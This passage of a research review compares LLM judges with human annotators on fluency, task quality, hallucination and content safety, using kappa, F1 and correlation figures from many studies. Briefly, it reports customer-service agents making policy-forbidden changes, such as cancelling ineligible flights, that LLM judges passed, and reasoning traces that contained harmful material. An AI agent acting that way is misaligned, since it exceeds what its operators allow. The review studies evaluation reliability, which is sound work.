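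The Bengali result is stranger because GPT-4 did worse than chance. Its weighted F1 was 0.22 (0.15 with the simple rubric), while picking one of the three scores at random would give at least a third. To do worse than random guessing, a judge has to differ from people systematically, for example by giving a 2 to texts that people consistently mark down. *METAL*'s other results suggest that GPT-4 did this. When only two of the three annotators agreed, it gave too many 2s and too few 1s. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model that often preferred the middle score, did better on Bengali acceptability, at 0.44, but this may only be because its errors happened to lower its F1 less.

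Bengali also stands out in an experiment described in the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). When a judge scored one text at a time, its agreement with people was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. A shortage of training data could explain this, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much better in Swahili than in Japanese.

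### When the reasons don't match the scores

*METAL* also compares the judges' justifications with the annotators' comments. PaLM 2, an older Google model, gave an Arabic summary a perfect score for acceptability but wrote that it "lacks natural rhythm and intonation". It also marked down a Chinese summary's content quality for adding nothing to the original passage, although a summary shouldn't add anything.

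Annotators and LLM judges can give a text the same score but have different opinions of it. All three annotators, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave a Turkish summary a 1 for acceptability, which the F1 score counts as full agreement. But one annotator called the text completely meaningless, which sounds more like a 0. GPT-4 considered its grammar correct but its phrasing stilted, while PaLM 2 found several grammatical errors and wrong words.

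The annotators weren't always right either. Two of them gave the Arabic summary a 1 for acceptability, but they mostly complained that it was too short and left things out, which are flaws of task quality. GPT-4 gave it a 2, which counts as an error although nobody had pointed to a problem with the Arabic. All three annotators gave a Hindi summary full marks for task quality, although one had noticed that it described a president as praising an incident he had condemned. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both gave it a 0, which seems the better score.

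The researchers picked these cases because they were interesting, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur. But if annotators let their rating on one criterion influence their rating on another, some of a judge's apparent errors on acceptability will be the annotators' own. Training the annotators doesn't necessarily prevent this, since people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

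### Do native speakers share an intuition?

The results may be weak because these criteria rest on native speakers' intuitions. Those intuitions may differ from person to person, leaving the LLM judge no consistent standard to match, or people may share an intuition that the judge lacks.

In *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (Penzo, Guerini and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote online discussions in which four to six speakers took sides on a controversial topic. Two experienced annotators rated 96 of the discussions from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Their agreement on naturalness, which covered flow, tone and word choice, was no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.00 and a Spearman correlation of 0.09. They agreed far more on stance consistency, or whether the speakers stuck to the side they had started on, with an alpha of 0.81.

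The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, followed the same pattern. Its alpha with the two annotators was 0.78 and 0.81 on stance consistency, but −0.24 and 0.16 on naturalness. The annotators didn't agree with each other on naturalness, so no judge could have agreed well with both. Penzo and colleagues then used o3-mini on 800 discussions, but only for the two criteria that concerned the speakers' stances.

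They suggest that the annotators' backgrounds may have mattered, since one had studied philosophy and the other computer engineering, but this is hard to test with only two people. The discussions also got high scores for naturalness, averaging between 4.00 and 4.46 depending on how the models had produced them, which left less variation to agree about. That can't be the only explanation, because the annotators gave even higher scores (4.29 to 4.73) for whether the speakers' changes of mind were believable, and their alpha there was 0.49.

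People disagreed about style in an older study too. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) compared ratings of about 300 short arguments from online debates. For clarity, alpha was 0.25 among three experts and 0.27 among students. For arrangement, or whether the argument proceeds in the right order, it was 0.26 and 0.39. However, the experts' agreement didn't exceed 0.45 on any of the 15 criteria, so they disagreed about logic as well as style. When PaLM 2 rated clarity three times with the same prompt, the alpha between its own ratings was up to 0.99. A judge can be very consistent on a question that divides people, so its consistency is no evidence that it is right.

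Native speakers can agree about fluency with enough preparation. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, with at least three native speakers rating each answer. Alpha for fluency was 0.82, almost as high as the 0.84 for factual accuracy about local matters. Alpha for fluency was 0.79 in Bengali and 0.82 in Japanese, the two languages in which GPT-4 had done badly on *METAL*'s summaries.

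To reach this agreement, Whitehouse and colleagues screened out unreliable annotators, had experts give the others feedback, and wrote rubrics that list concrete signs for each score, such as abrupt transitions, misused words or repetitive sentences. The agreement may therefore reflect the rubrics more than a shared sense of how the text sounds. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that fluency is just a matter of taste.

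The eight models that Whitehouse and colleagues tested as judges, including o3 and GPT-4.1, did worse than the annotators. All eight did worse on local facts than on fluency or any other criterion. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, F1 averaged over the five possible scores was 0.43 on tone, 0.32 on fluency and 0.23 on local facts.

Whitehouse and colleagues then used a judge to train Qwen3-4B to write more like a native speaker. In ten languages, native speakers rated its answers 0.36 points higher than before on a scale from 1 to 5. A second judge, trained on human ratings, rated them 0.86 points higher. The researchers suspect that judges favor an exaggerated version of native style. Training Qwen3-4B with a similar judge may also have contributed to the gap.

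The best evidence that judges lack a native speaker's sense of how a language sounds comes from Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), the judges' scores correlated with those of native speakers at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 (not statistically significant) for the quality of the Bashkir itself. On that last criterion, the judges preferred GPT-2, a model from 2019, to the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers preferred YandexGPT. We would expect these results if the judges had learned some of the rules of Bashkir but not how it normally sounds. However, the difference between the correlations for coherence and Bashkir quality could be due to chance, and even the 0.46 for grammar is not high.

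### Can a rater point to the flaw?

Another explanation is that when two raters disagree about whether a sentence is awkward, neither can cite a line that settles it. By contrast, they can settle whether the reopening date in the library summary is wrong by checking the notice. Stance consistency in the online discussions is more like the library date, since a rater can find the message in which a speaker changes sides.

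*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) fits this explanation well. Two annotators marked whether they agreed with a judge's labels for 100 texts. After settling their differences, they accepted 99% of the labels for sentiment, 97% for topic and 89% for formality, but only 73% for fluency. Before that discussion, their kappa with each other on fluency was only 0.24. They were also much more likely to accept very high or very low fluency scores than middling ones, and they accepted only 55% of the judge's 3s.

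Fluency had more possible scores than sentiment or topic, so the judge had more ways to be wrong. The annotators also saw the judge's answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to accept it. The true gap between fluency and the other criteria could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

Other results from 2026 fit this explanation less well. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compared a judge with people on 360 conversations from tests of coding agents, using a three-point scale. The quadratic kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Under the explanation above, agreement should be higher for coherence, because a rater can point to two contradictory messages more easily than to an unnatural tone. The study attributes the lower figure partly to the difficulty of following the logic of an entire conversation, which would make contradictions hard to find.

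In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), an LLM judge also agreed with people better on fluency than on whether a text followed its instructions. The researchers traced most of the difference to texts that merely restated or refined the instruction, which people considered weak responses but the judge considered good ones. Once they allowed for this mismatch, agreement on instructions was close to agreement on fluency. The raters could all see the relevant words here, but they disagreed because they applied different rules to them.

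Concrete evidence in the text probably does help raters, then, but only if they can find it and agree on what it means. This may be part of why *MENLO*'s annotators did so well, since their rubric listed the signs to look for and how much each should count.

### Too few badly written texts

Current models rarely write broken sentences, so a random sample of their output contains few clear failures. This makes kappa and correlations lower and less stable, even for a good judge.

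The results above give this explanation some support. Agreement among annotators on acceptability rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the 2023 data to an average of 0.79 on *METAL*'s more varied summaries, although the annotators' extra training must have helped too. GPT-4 didn't benefit in the same way. The more varied summaries mostly revealed how often it disagreed with annotators in languages other than English, so a shortage of bad texts had been hiding this weakness as well as lowering its kappa.

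The highest agreement on fluency comes from a study whose texts probably did include some clear failures. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) is about methods for changing individual facts in a trained model. An LLM judge and human raters scored 100 outputs for fluency, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.75. The judge was no more generous than the raters on average, with a mean score of 4.34 compared with their 4.39.

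Editing a model can damage its ability to write, and a few garbled outputs would be enough to produce a high Pearson correlation. They would raise the Spearman correlation less, and it was lower. If garbled outputs explain the high Pearson correlation, the judge was good at telling garbled text from normal text. But someone choosing between two competent chatbots needs a judge that can rank normal texts, and a sample like this one is poor evidence that this judge can.

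### What judges detect but don't report

A judge can also fail at the last step, when it turns what it has encoded about a text into a score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as the models scored news summaries from SummEval. On 320 summaries, agreement with human experts (alpha) was 0.50 for Gemma and 0.59 for Qwen on coherence, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency.

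If one rater is much stricter than the other throughout, alpha can fall below zero even when they would rank the texts in the same order, so a negative alpha doesn't necessarily mean that the judges preferred clumsy sentences. Haldar and colleagues point out that the rubric may have made the judges too strict, because it asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries in SummEval are in lowercase.

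The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the experts' scores from the numbers inside the judge just before it answers. The probe's alpha for fluency was 0.56 with Gemma and 0.60 with Qwen, compared with at most 0.14 for simple properties of the text alone. Both models' internal numbers therefore contained a good deal of information about fluency that their scores didn't reflect.

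The probe did have an unfair advantage, since it had learned how strict the experts were from 1,280 of their ratings. When Haldar and colleagues used the same kind of training to adjust the judges' output, its agreement with the experts improved but remained below the probe's. The judges' failure on fluency was therefore partly a difference in strictness, which a developer could correct with a sample of human ratings. The rest of the failure occurred because the judges' scores didn't reflect all the relevant information in the models.

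## Task quality and other criteria that can be checked

Hada and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 did worst on task quality, measured by weighted F1, but Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2026 that LLM judges came closest to people on this criterion. The two studies share some authors and define task quality in nearly the same way, so wording probably doesn't explain the conflict. Most of it comes from the choice of statistic, but the 2026 results also help explain why judges do better on some criteria than on others.

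### Five judges and three raters

Mukherjee and colleagues reused human ratings from *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that answer questions in Indian languages. They analyzed 1,182 answers from 27 models, in eight languages, to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people had independently scored each answer for task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucination. The dataset already included GPT-4's scores, and the researchers added DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B as judges.

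One study treats task quality as the only one of its three criteria with a verifiable answer. For example, one user asked in Malayalam which documents are needed to open a bank account. There is a standard list of these documents, and all five LLM judges and all three human annotators gave the response full marks.

The next table shows the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people. Each correlation is between two individual raters, so none is raised by averaging scores across raters.

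| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucination | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On acceptability, two judges agree with each other as much as two people do, but a judge and a person agree much less. A developer who checked only whether several judges gave similar scores could easily conclude that they judge as people do. In health, finance and everyday life, judge–person agreement was 85% to 92% of the human level on task quality, and 49% to 66% on the other two criteria.

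Single raters are noisy, which lowers all of these correlations. A standard correction estimates the correlation between the average of very many such judges and the average of very many such people:

r_JH / √(r_JJ × r_HH)

The value calculated from the table's judge–person, judge–judge and person–person correlations is 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucination and 0.58 for acceptability. The judges' shared view is therefore fairly close to people's shared view on task quality, and much further from it on acceptability.

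Even the task quality result is good only compared with how well people agree with each other. A correlation of 0.418 means that one judge's scores account for about 17% of the variation in one person's scores, whereas another person's scores would account for about 22%.

### Holding one rater out

The judges' average correlation with the mean of all three people's task quality scores was 0.519, while the correlation between two people was only 0.474. These figures aren't directly comparable, because scores tend to correlate more highly with a mean than with one person's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore set one person's scores aside, averaged the other two people's, and compared both the judge and the person they had set aside with that average. They repeated this for each of the three people and averaged the results.

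They report the results as angles. Take one rater's scores for all 1,182 answers, subtract the rater's average from each, and treat the list as an arrow in a space with 1,182 dimensions. The angle θ between two raters' arrows is given by

cos θ = |r|

where r is their Pearson correlation. At 0° the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and at 90° they are unrelated. (Because of the absolute value, the angle alone can't distinguish a positive correlation from a negative one.)

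| Criterion | Average judge | Person set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° (r ≈ 0.49) | 56.4° (r ≈ 0.55) |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° (r ≈ 0.25) | 64.4° (r ≈ 0.43) |
| Hallucination | 73.1° (r ≈ 0.29) | 63.8° (r ≈ 0.44) |

For a single criterion, the angle is another way of writing the correlation. The judges' correlations are again 88%, 58% and 66% of the human ones, so this comparison confirms the first table and adds little, except to show that the judges appeared to beat people on task quality because the target was easier. One judge did get slightly closer than the average person on task quality, at 55.3°. On the other two criteria, the best judges were well behind the average person, at 67.3° and 70.8°.

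The researchers also looked for a way to predict which criteria would cause trouble before running any judge. From the human scores alone, they calculated how many independent directions the raters' scores varied in:

d_R = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs measure how much of the variation lies in each direction, and with three raters d_R is between 1 and 3. It was about 2.1 for task quality and between 2.3 and 2.5 for the other two criteria. If the three raters' scores are equally spread out and each pair of raters correlates at r, the formula reduces to 3 / (1 + 2r²), so d_R is largely human-human agreement in another form. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that d_R predicted nothing further once they controlled for that agreement.

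### The narrow range of judges' scores

The judges' scores varied less than a person's, with a standard deviation 69% as large on task quality, 73% on acceptability and 78% on hallucination. They varied least on task quality, where the judges agreed with people best, so the narrower spread can't explain why agreement was worse on the other two criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues also adjusted the judges' scores to match how often people gave each score, while keeping the judges' order. This changed the angles by at most 0.13°.

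Correlation doesn't account for a judge's narrow range of scores, which matters to anyone who acts on the scores themselves. Quadratic kappa accounts for both a narrow range and general leniency. For task quality, it was 0.339 between a judge and a person and 0.464 between two people, so judges reached 73% of the human level. They reached 52% for acceptability and 56% for hallucination. Task quality still has the highest percentage, but judges are closer to people in how they rank answers than in the scores they give.

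### Adding judges

Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores within every possible group of the five judges and compared these averages with the human annotations in the same way as before.

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
| Hallucination | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |

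On task quality, two LLM judges together agreed more closely with the other human annotators than a single annotator did. On acceptability and hallucination, even all five judges together agreed no more closely than a single annotator, although comparing a panel with an individual favors the panel.

The study concludes that no number of such judges would catch up with one person on either of these two criteria. This goes further than the evidence. To extrapolate beyond five judges, the researchers assumed that each new judge brings about 0.6 times the improvement of the one before, but the benefit of averaging usually tails off more slowly. With k judges, the expected correlation with one person is

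r_JH / √[(1 + (k − 1)r_JJ) / k]

For hallucination, this formula reproduces the measured results for two to five judges to within about 0.3° and predicts that about eight judges would match one person. For acceptability, its prediction levels off at 0.35, compared with 0.36 between two people, a difference too small to tell which is higher. The practical conclusion changes less, because even if eight models match one annotator, they still share errors that averaging over more models won't remove.

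### Training them

For training, Mukherjee and colleagues used a second dataset, in which people and LLM judges had scored answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Agreement was far lower than on the first dataset. Fourteen untrained judges correlated with the human ratings at 0.093 on average and with each other at 0.180. When the judges chose between two answers, their kappa was 0.128 with people and 0.445 with each other.

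Some of this may reflect what people want from health advice. One user asked how to complain about a local health center that was demanding money. The researchers say the LLM judges favored detailed instructions for filing a complaint, while people also wanted the answer to recognize that the user depended on the center and might fear retaliation. The researchers chose this example by hand to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

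The human ratings could also be noisy. They came from 15 annotators, but the released data don't identify who gave which rating, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed with each other. A correlation of 0.093 would be a serious failure if the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.5, but a much smaller one if they correlated at 0.15.

The researchers trained three open models on 5,683 human ratings and 2,935 human choices between answers. Training increased the spread of the models' scores from 32% to 108% of the human spread, but raised their average correlation with human ratings only from 0.081 to 0.132. At most 3.5% of the change in scores was in the direction of the human ratings. The trained models used the whole scale, but mostly not for the answers that people would have rated high or low. On completeness, training lowered the correlation from 0.134 to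 0.079.

Examples in the prompt worked somewhat better. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, reached 0.184 with three human-rated answers in its prompt, both before and after training, so the training added nothing on this overall measure. GPT-5.5 reached 0.123 without examples. None of these experiments covered task quality, and training may work better where the human ratings follow a clearer standard.

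### Why the 2023 result pointed the other way

The published figures show that the choice of statistic explains the reversed ranking. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was already highest on task quality in 2023. The two studies therefore rank these three criteria in the same order when agreement is corrected for chance.

Skewed labels made weighted F1 misleading. In *METAL*, where more of the texts had flaws, GPT-4 did better on task quality than on acceptability even by weighted F1. In the 2026 data, task quality scores were spread almost evenly over 0, 1 and 2, while acceptability scores were more lopsided. This difference may have helped the judges' correlation on task quality. Skew doesn't explain the weak result on hallucination, where roughly 30% to 40% of the answers had the rarer label. On acceptability, skew would also have lowered the correlation between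 two people, but the judges' correlation with people was still well below that.

Differences between the tasks may also have affected agreement, but the data can't show how much. The 2023 texts were documents, continuations and summaries, and the 2026 texts were answers to questions. It is probably easier to check whether an answer explains the difference between a debit card and a credit card than whether a long document does everything its prompt asked. Some of the 27 models were also weak in Indian languages, and judges and people can easily agree on an answer that fails completely. To separate these effects, researchers would need the same judges to score both kinds of text.

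GPT-4's agreement with people already followed this order in 2023, so newer judges aren't needed to explain it. It is less clear whether newer judges raised the level of agreement, because the 2026 averages include GPT-4 and don't separate its results by criterion. But in the larger dataset that Watts and colleagues collected, GPT-4's average kappa with people across the three criteria was 0.31, compared with 0.10 on the same criteria in 2023. Human-human agreement was similar in both studies, so the different texts probably explain much of the improvement.

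### Hallucination with and without a source

Mukherjee and colleagues group hallucination with acceptability as a subjective criterion. Whether an answer makes something up is a matter of fact, but a rater who doesn't know the relevant facts has to rely on how plausible the answer sounds, which varies from person to person.

Agreement is much higher when the judge is given the facts it needs to check. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested judges on QAGS, a dataset in which raters compare a summary with the article it came from. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.72 with the annotators' combined labels, while individual annotators reached 0.74. GPT-4o did nearly as well as a person because both could find the relevant sentence in the article and see whether the summary contradicted it.

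The question-answering data included no article, so the annotators had to search online to check for hallucinations, and some of them found the concept hard to understand. Mukherjee and colleagues prompted their judges not to browse and to use only general knowledge and the text, so the judges and the annotators worked from different evidence. The annotators probably didn't all find the same pages either, which may be one reason they correlated with each other at only 0.364.

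The rating form may have widened the gap. If an annotator marked an answer as gibberish, it automatically got the lowest score on all three criteria, including hallucination. GPT-4 scored each criterion in a separate call, so it could reasonably give gibberish a good hallucination score for containing no false claims. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

QAGS is also in English, and judges may be worse at checking facts in Odia or Kannada regardless of the evidence they have. The cleanest test would be to give judges the same answers with and without a source. Still, better evidence seems to help people too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers rated answers to legal questions while able to consult the official answers and relevant documents. Their kappa was 0.88, although the task would otherwise have required legal expertise.

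The LLM judge in that study matched the human ratings on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. Nearly all of its errors were rejections of answers that people had accepted. It rejected 15% of those answers, but accepted only about 3% of the ones people had rejected. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but left out detail. The judge and the human raters disagreed more about how complete an answer has to be to count as correct than about what the law said, and a rubric could have specified how complete answers had to be.

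### What makes a criterion checkable for a judge

A criterion can have a definite answer and still be hard for a particular judge to check. Bavaresco and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with human ratings, which they call JUDGE-BENCH, and ran 11 models from 2024 or earlier on them. These are the kappas of two of the judges on some of the datasets:

| What the judge had to decide | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B |
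|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers follows the instruction | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| The same, when the worse answer looks better on the surface | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Whether a summary is consistent with its source | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Whether the reasoning in a math solution is sound | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Whether reasoning about everyday situations is sound | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The two reasoning rows come from the same project and use similar questions about each chain of reasoning, but kappa is several times higher for math than for everyday reasoning. One likely reason is that a judge can recalculate each step of a math problem, while everyday reasoning depends on assumptions that raters may not share. How engaging a text is can't be checked by calculation either, and every model's scores for it correlated weakly with people's.

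Checkability doesn't explain all the differences in agreement in JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o rated the acceptability of sentences from English conversations, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 and 0.69 on two datasets, compared with about 0.80 for individual annotators. People had written or spoken those sentences, and Bavaresco and colleagues found that all the models agreed with annotators better on human language than on generated text. A judge that can recognize an odd sentence in an English conversation may still be poor at comparing the quality of two chatbots' fluent answers.

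In the instruction-following rows, Mixtral-8x22B's kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.20 when the answer that ignored the instruction was more polished or engaging. The judge had all the information it needed in both cases, since it saw the instruction and both answers, but it evidently based many of its verdicts on surface quality. This worked as long as the better-looking answer also followed the instruction. Asking models to reason step by step before answering didn't reliably improve agreement across the datasets.

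A judge may also lack the knowledge to check an answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found a strong connection between whether a judge can answer a question correctly and how well it grades other answers to it. Overall agreement can hide this. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 questions, and it matches experts on 95% of the answers to those questions but only 60% of the answers to the other 20. Its overall agreement is 88%, even though its grades are unreliable on the questions it can't answer.

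Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. With better reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4o did with model-written references. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two answers, which takes less knowledge than working out the right one. In the library example, the judge wouldn't need to know when the library reopens if its prompt included the notice.

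Agreement can be very high when a recent model checks a list of specific requirements. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 checked whether an AI agent had met detailed requirements on 50 tasks. It matched people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge agreed with each other no better than the judge agreed with people. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, reports almost the same result for individual requirements, with 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89.

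Small error rates add up when many decisions go into one result. *SkillForgeBench* had about 19 decisions per task. If a 3.6% disagreement rate were spread over them at random, the judge and the person would differ at least once on about half of the tasks. On one of the benchmark's strict scores, the judge's first run gave 26% and people gave 20%, though the second run matched people exactly.

### A judge that repeats itself

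Judges can do far worse on tasks whose correct outcome is recorded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examined customer service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database of flight bookings or shop orders. The benchmark stores the correct final state of the database for each task, so a program can check the agent's result against it. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the agent's database commands but did not see the correct final state.

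Across 2,160 conversations, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but its verdict matched the benchmark's recorded outcome only 56.2% of the time. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark recorded as failures, and failed only 17 of those recorded as passes.

By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would have matched the recorded outcome 53.4% of the time, and the kappa between the judge and the benchmark is only about 0.07. The judge's high consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that passes nearly every conversation will nearly always repeat its verdict.

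Other studies have found the same combination of consistency and error. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when a judgment was repeated, but they were strongly biased by an answer's position in the prompt. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges on edits that left the scored property unchanged and on edits that changed it. Among judges that were stable under the first kind of edit, with an average stability of 0.945, responsiveness to the second kind was only 0.319.

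The benchmark's recorded outcome isn't a perfect measure of task quality either. Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the conversations by hand, without seeing any automated verdict, for whether the agent had handled the request correctly. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the recorded outcome matched their labels 81.8% of the time and the judge matched them 58.4% of the time. Almost all of the judge's errors were passes that the annotators had marked as fails. The judge therefore did poorly against human labels too, although one of the two annotators was the study's author and both worked for the same organization.

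In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the company's policy didn't allow, such as canceling a flight that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The judge passed all 11. It had no copy of the policy, and these conversations could end politely with a satisfied customer. But when Im added the policy to the prompt, the judge still passed all 11. Some conversations had been cut for length, but giving the judge the full versions made almost no difference.

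Without the policy, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels for task correctness 73.7% of the time and missed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the annotators had found nothing wrong, and its agreement on task correctness fell to 58.0%. A simple rule that only compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one reached 76.6% agreement and caught all 11, though it had the advantage of using the benchmark's own record of which tasks called for a change.

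People also had trouble applying the policy. The two annotators agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with it. After they met to settle on a definition and judged the conversations again, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was only 0.306. None of the main automated methods matched their final labels more often than a rule that labeled every conversation compliant. Although the policy was written down, the annotators still had to decide what the agent should have done in each case, and they often disagreed.

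## Content safety criteria

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 had a perfect weighted F1 on problematic content but a kappa of zero. The library summary from the earlier example is a typical case. Nobody would find it offensive, so any two raters would agree about it, even if they were bad at recognizing harm.

Agreement on safety is high partly because few of the texts are harmful, and partly because raters usually answer only yes or no, which leaves fewer ways to disagree than a longer scale. But some of the agreement may be real, because overt harm, such as a slur or instructions for hurting someone, is visible in the text to both LLM judges and people.

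### Test sets with almost no harmful texts

Hada and colleagues studied an application that had instructions to avoid problematic content, and they report that the ratings showed none. The perfect F1 is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 could recognize harmful text.

*METAL* had GPT-4 write bad summaries on purpose to get more varied texts, but this added little variety in content safety. The annotators found problematic content in 27 of the 520 deliberately bad summaries and 23 of the 480 good ones, or 5% overall. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's content filters interfered.

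A judge that flagged none of the 1,000 summaries would have a weighted F1 of about 0.93. GPT-4 averaged 0.94 over the ten languages with the simple rubric and 0.90 with the detailed one, so by this measure it did little or no better than flagging nothing. *METAL* nevertheless describes GPT-4 as very effective at identifying problematic content.

In French, the annotators agreed with each other completely, but GPT-4's F1 with them fell from 0.95 to 0.87 when it used the detailed rubric, possibly because this rubric counts misinformation as problematic. GPT-4 may therefore have flagged summaries that were only inaccurate. Annotators could also be confused about the criterion. One called a Hindi summary problematic because it involved gun violence, although the news story it summarized was about gun violence.

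In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), agreement on toxicity could not be calculated because the LLM judge's scores did not vary. It gave every conversation a 5, meaning "not toxic at all". The human ratings averaged 4.70, which the study interprets as a shared view that the conversations were harmless. But their standard deviation was 0.74, which is only possible if some ratings were below 4, so the human annotators evidently objected to something in a few conversations.

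A judge's flags are also less trustworthy when harmful text is rare. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found this with an older kind of automatic classifier. After researchers made a model much less toxic, human annotators considered most of the texts the classifier still rated as likely toxic to be false alarms.

Collecting more human ratings of harmful texts would help, but it means paying people to read abuse. Watts and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke toxic answers in Hindi and scored the answers with an LLM judge and a list of blocked words. They did not use human raters, for ethical reasons, so how well their judge agrees with people on safety is unknown.

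### Yes or no

Two raters who pick among three scores at random agree a third of the time, and with two scores they agree half the time. A yes-or-no scale therefore raises the percentage agreement expected by chance. It also hides differences of degree. If one rater calls an insult "mild" and another calls it "severe", they disagree on a three-point scale, but both would answer "yes" if asked whether the text is offensive.

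Yes-or-no scoring can't be the main explanation for high agreement on safety. Hallucination was also scored yes or no in Mukherjee and colleagues' 2026 data, but LLM judges agreed with people much less on it than on task quality, which had three possible scores.

### A sample with more harm in it

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with people on texts that included many harmful ones. They studied whether reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before the final answer, produce harmful material in the trace even when the answer looks safe. To check their judges, they selected 80 traces and answers, balanced across cases where the trace, the answer, both or neither had been rated unsafe.

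Three people and two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored each text from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk) on 20 principles, such as physical harm, privacy and child safety. A score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of individual raters.

| Text and statistic | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace, kappa (unsafe or not) | 0.717 | 0.623 | 0.708 |
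| Final answer, kappa (unsafe or not) | 0.748 | 0.683 | 0.741 |
| Reasoning trace, correlation (1 to 5) | 0.780 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Final answer, correlation (1 to 5) | 0.809 | 0.780 | 0.820 |
| Reasoning trace, same score (1 to 5) | 85.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Final answer, same score (1 to 5) | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.7% |

This is much better evidence than a perfect F1 on harmless texts. The kappas are far above zero and the correlations on the five-point scale are high, so the agreement doesn't depend on having only two labels. The comparison with people is also fair, since every figure compares one rater with another. Judges slightly exceeded the human level here, while on linguistic acceptability, judges in the 2026 data reached only 58% of the human level in the same kind of comparison.

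Eighty texts are too few to establish that judges agree with people better than people agree with each other. If each rater gave each text a single label and half the texts were unsafe, a kappa of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 0.16, which is larger than the judges' lead over people (0.09 for reasoning traces and 0.06 for final answers). The 20 scores per text add some precision, but much less than 20 times as many texts would, because a rater who misreads a text may get several of its scores wrong. The 80 texts also include both traces and answers, so each kappa may be based on only about 40 texts.

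Pooling the 20 principles probably also raised the kappas, because most principles are irrelevant to any given text. If someone asks how to poison a meal, raters who agree that the answer concerns physical harm and doesn't infringe copyright raise the kappa, but those judgments are easier than deciding whether a borderline answer is a 3 or a 4. The published averages don't show whether agreement was as good on bias or cultural respect as on physical harm.

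Finally, the researchers used the judges' own scores to sort texts into the groups they sampled from. This ensured a supply of harmful texts, but it means the sample can't show how often the judges miss harm in ordinary use. Li and colleagues do show that judges can agree well with people on a mixture of harms when harmful texts are common, but not which kinds of harm account for that agreement.

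### Violence and regulated advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) looks at each kind of harm separately. The study had no human labels, so its results show whether judges agree with themselves and with each other, not with people. Still, if six judges give different answers, they can't all match the same annotator.

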